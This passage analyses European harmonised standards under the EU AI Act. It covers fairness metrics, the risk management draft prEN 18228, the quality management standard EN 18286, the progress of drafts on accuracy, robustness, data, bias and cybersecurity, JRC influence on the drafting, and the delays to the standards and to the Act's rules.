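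Even choosing a measure of fairness is partly a legal and moral decision, because common definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 job applicants in group A are qualified, but only 1,000 of 4,000 in group B. A hiring tool has the same error rates for both groups, wrongly rejecting 10 percent of qualified applicants and wrongly accepting 5 percent of unqualified ones. Yet about 95 percent of the people it accepts from group A are qualified (900 of 950), compared with 86 percent from group B (900 of 1,050). An employer who notices may start to trust the tool's recommendations less for group B. Gornet and Maxwell cite a real dispute of this type over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. It was fair by one measure and unfair to African Americans by another.

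The JRC's best reply is that it does not ask standards bodies to set a permitted level of discrimination. Article 9(8) already makes providers choose thresholds, and a standard that did not address them would leave providers to choose with less scrutiny. Passing the test also would not settle whether the tool discriminates unlawfully. The Act applies without prejudice to existing EU law on fundamental rights and employment, as the European Commission stressed in its May 2024 webinar, so a rejected applicant can still go to court.

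This reply works for measurement but less well for the limit. Gornet and Maxwell themselves want common methods that let authorities and the public compare systems, and a requirement to report both error rates and the confidence interval would help them do so. But if the standard accepts the provider's reasons for setting the limit at 5 points, the provider gains a presumption of conformity for a value judgement that no public body has made. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns more generally that heavy reliance on harmonised standards may shift regulatory power to private actors.

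A public body could set the limits for the most sensitive uses, much as Pouget and Zuhdi propose. The Commission could do this under Article 41 of the Act, which lets it adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", where harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggests a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. The Commission or such an institute could set a limit for recruitment tools and be publicly accountable for it, while the standard specified how to measure the gap.

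## How far the European standards meet the JRC's criteria

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, even where fundamental rights are at stake. In most other respects it corrects the faults that the JRC found in the ISO/IEC documents. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. The complete 71-page draft is for sale, but the preview in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* contains its scope, most of its definitions and every clause heading.

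### Risk management: prEN 18228

The draft uses the Act's definition of risk and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Harm means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. An interference counts even if it causes no loss and nobody notices it, as when covert surveillance interferes with people's privacy, which is the draft's example. The bank with the credit-scoring system could therefore no longer give discrimination a low priority on the grounds that it is unlikely to come to light.

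Before the provider looks at any particular risk, its management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider turns this policy into criteria for each risk that remains after countermeasures (the residual risk) and for all such risks together. It also writes a risk management plan and keeps its records in a file. For the recruitment tool, one criterion could be the 5-point limit on the gap in wrongful rejections.

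Next, the provider starts the risk analysis by describing the tool's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could lead to harm. It then identifies hazards and the situations that expose people to them. For example, training data from firms that mostly hired men could be a hazard, and a woman who applies through the tool would be in a hazardous situation. The provider estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm and evaluates the risk. The following clauses cover testing, including test plans and tests in real-world conditions, and a hierarchy of measures for reducing risk. The provider verifies that its measures work and evaluates the residual risks, first individually and then overall. It continues to collect and review information after the tool is on the market.

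This process applies to a specific system throughout its life, as the JRC wanted. However, only about three pages cover testing, which is enough for rules on planning and reporting but hardly for methods suited to particular kinds of system. Whether providers' tests will be comparable depends mostly on other standards.

The decision not to set acceptable levels of risk follows the practice for medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971, also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the levels, and it too excludes business risks. JTC 21 took definitions for prEN 18228 from this standard and from ISO/IEC guides on safety. The draft therefore departs less from international standards than it may seem to, because it draws on ISO's work on product safety instead of its work on AI management. The precedent is limited, though, because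 makers of medical devices can also draw on detailed standards for particular devices and decades of clinical experience, while providers of recruitment software have little that compares.

prEN 18228 has an annex of about five pages on how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. The definitions distinguish absolute rights, which may never be limited, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. A provider therefore cannot set a tolerable rate of interference with an absolute right. Privacy is a qualified right, so the provider has to decide how much interference with it can be justified.

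The annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements, so a provider could ignore it and still conform. The JRC's complaint about guidance therefore applies here too. The draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society" and describes consultation as useful for setting the criteria. A company that sells recruitment software would have to judge for itself what society accepts, which is the kind of private decision Gornet and Maxwell object to. Another informative annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria and could help an assessor challenge a poorly supported judgement.

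### The first cited standard: EN 18286

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) is the October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21, reported that the draft failed to win enough national votes and drew 1,288 comments. The final wording may therefore differ.

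Under the draft, the provider first works out which legal requirements apply to its AI systems and chooses a strategy for meeting them. Top management adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities, including a role for approving measures against risk. The provider must also ensure its staff are competent, control its suppliers, manage changes to its systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Most of this would be familiar to a company that follows ISO's general quality standard.

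The clauses on design and testing are closer to what the JRC wanted. The provider must translate the law into unambiguous, verifiable requirements for each AI system, including requirements for its accuracy and robustness. Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. They must also describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test. A provider that tested the recruitment tool for bias without any criterion for passing would violate this clause. A provider that set a limit of 30 points would be harder to fault, because the clause requires the plan to be "appropriate" to the tool's purpose but gives no way of judging that.

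EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act. It also covers technical documentation and risk management, but following those clauses does not show that a system is accurate or secure. For accuracy and security, the draft lets a provider use other harmonised standards, the Commission's common specifications, or its own technical solutions, which it must justify with objective evidence that they meet the law. Since the citation, the recruitment company can rely on the standard for its internal organisation, but it must still show separately that the tool works well enough.

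EN 18286 borrows from ISO/IEC 42001 without depending on it. According to notes in the draft, several clauses, including those on management's duties and quality objectives, are modified versions of clauses in 42001. The main change is the purpose, since EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements.

The draft also has an informative annex, about a page long, that matches its clauses to those of 42001. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore somewhat overstates the gap in finding no authoritative mapping between the two. Still, a certified company will not be able to tell from the annex which of its existing audits it can reuse.

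The first standard the Commission cited is about organisations, even though the JRC and the Commission's own checklist both emphasise products. This is most likely because the standard was ready first. It went to enquiry about half a year before the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity. Its drafters could adapt existing quality management clauses and did not have to agree on how to measure robustness. The order of citation is therefore poor evidence that the Commission cares less about product criteria.

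### Accuracy, robustness, data, bias and cybersecurity

JTC 21 has made less progress in these five areas, where product criteria matter most. The table combines entries from several standards bodies, including those in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Citation took effect on 14 October 2026 |
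| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submission to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Submission to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submission to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft, with the date January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
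| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Data | prEN 18284 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still in development in July 2026 |

In February 2026, a single draft covered both accuracy and robustness, and the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission. JTC 21 has since split the two-part series on trustworthiness into five parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, dates the separate project on accuracy to August, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. DIN still lists part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below it is about transparency. The experts can presumably reuse the February text for the new projects.

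The published scope of the accuracy standard lists only "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It does not specify whether providers will have to justify their choice of metric or how they should treat a confidence interval. More specific standards may settle some of this. JTC 21 is working on evaluation methods for computer vision and, jointly with ISO/IEC, for systems that process language. The language-processing standard includes quantitative metrics and requirements on how to apply them, which is the kind of detail that Tamponi and colleagues want in standards under the general ones.

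Robustness is hard to standardise partly because research has not yet produced accepted good practice. In August 2024, JTC 21 noted on its internal dashboard, which appears in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), that little material existed beyond an ISO/IEC report on neural networks, "since this is the frontier of research at the moment".

The data draft matches the JRC's criteria more closely. It defines metrics and methods for assessing whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct, as ETUC reported in February 2026. The June 2025 version, which Davenport outlines in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, also covers poisoned data and the independence of test data. Without that independence, a recruitment tool tested on slightly altered copies of its training CVs would appear more accurate than it is. Davenport, who leads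 the working group responsible, asks how anyone can standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", which the Act used in 2024 to limit the use of sensitive data for correcting bias.

The companion draft on bias covers bias from skewed datasets and from algorithm design, but only if the provider or deployer did not intend it, judged by their specifications for the system. If a company wrote a preference for younger applicants into its specifications, the resulting bias might fall outside the standard, though the Act and equality law would still apply. The final text should prevent providers from using specifications to avoid measuring a disparity.

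JTC 21 chose to write its own cybersecurity specifications. A related international document, ISO/IEC 27090, offers guidance on security threats to AI, and the 2024 dashboard suggests adopting it only as a technical report, which sets no requirements. This is consistent with the JRC's complaint that existing work on attacks against AI is mostly guidance. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the European draft was submitted to enquiry, but this is little indication of how testable its requirements are.

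### The refusal of joint development and the JRC's influence

In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. It also adopted proposals for separate European standards on quality management and conformity assessment, as ETUC reported that September. But it continued to develop a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, under ISO/IEC leadership and planned to adopt several international standards on data quality.

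The refusal came within months of the May 2024 webinar where Soler Garrido criticised the ISO/IEC documents, but the newsletter does not mention the JRC, and the timing alone does not prove influence. The evidence of JRC influence is stronger for the accuracy requirements. On the 2024 dashboard, JTC 21 merged planned requirements for defining accuracy thresholds into the trustworthiness standard and noted that their scope and depth needed "alignment" with the Commission and the JRC.

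JRC staff also had formal access to the committee. CEN and CENELEC gave them the status of a "European Institutional Stakeholder", according to the European Commission, and they worked with Commission officials to monitor the standards. Only about a dozen officials, including JRC staff, took part in the February 2025 review of the drafts. This shows that the JRC could influence the texts, but not which clauses changed as a result. Outsiders can't easily trace such changes because JTC 21's drafts are confidential. On 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness in this work.

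### The cost in time

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and the next one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, a draft due by the end of 2026 may skip the separate formal vote if national members approve it at enquiry. The quality management draft did not get that approval, and experts had to revise it before CEN and CENELEC could adopt it in July 2026.

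EU legislators then postponed the rules themselves. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the requirements for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a package to reduce burdens on businesses (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Job applicants and borrowers must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, though they can still rely on equality and data protection law.

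CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards. Neither CEN-CENELEC nor ETUC estimates how much of the delay comes from writing new European texts. JTC 21 regarded international work as a way to "speed up delivery", so its decision to write its own standards probably added some delay.

However, joint development was not reliably faster. ISO/IEC was drafting the joint logging standard by August 2024 and had not finished it by July 2026, when CEN and CENELEC published the European standard on quality management. One pair of standards is too few to show which route is faster, especially since quality management had more existing material to build on. Adopting a finished ISO/IEC text is quick, as CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 about a month after its enquiry closed. However, that standard will not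 give providers a presumption of conformity.

Some of the delay came after the drafting. The experts finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but it did not go to enquiry until May 2026. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Choosing a joint text in 2024 would not have avoided the Commission's assessment or the public enquiry.

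The new dates still leave little time to finish the two drafts on accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At that pace, the two drafts would have to enter enquiry by December 2026 for the Commission to cite them by December 2027, when the rules for recruitment tools begin to apply. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but only if the national members approve the drafts at the first attempt.
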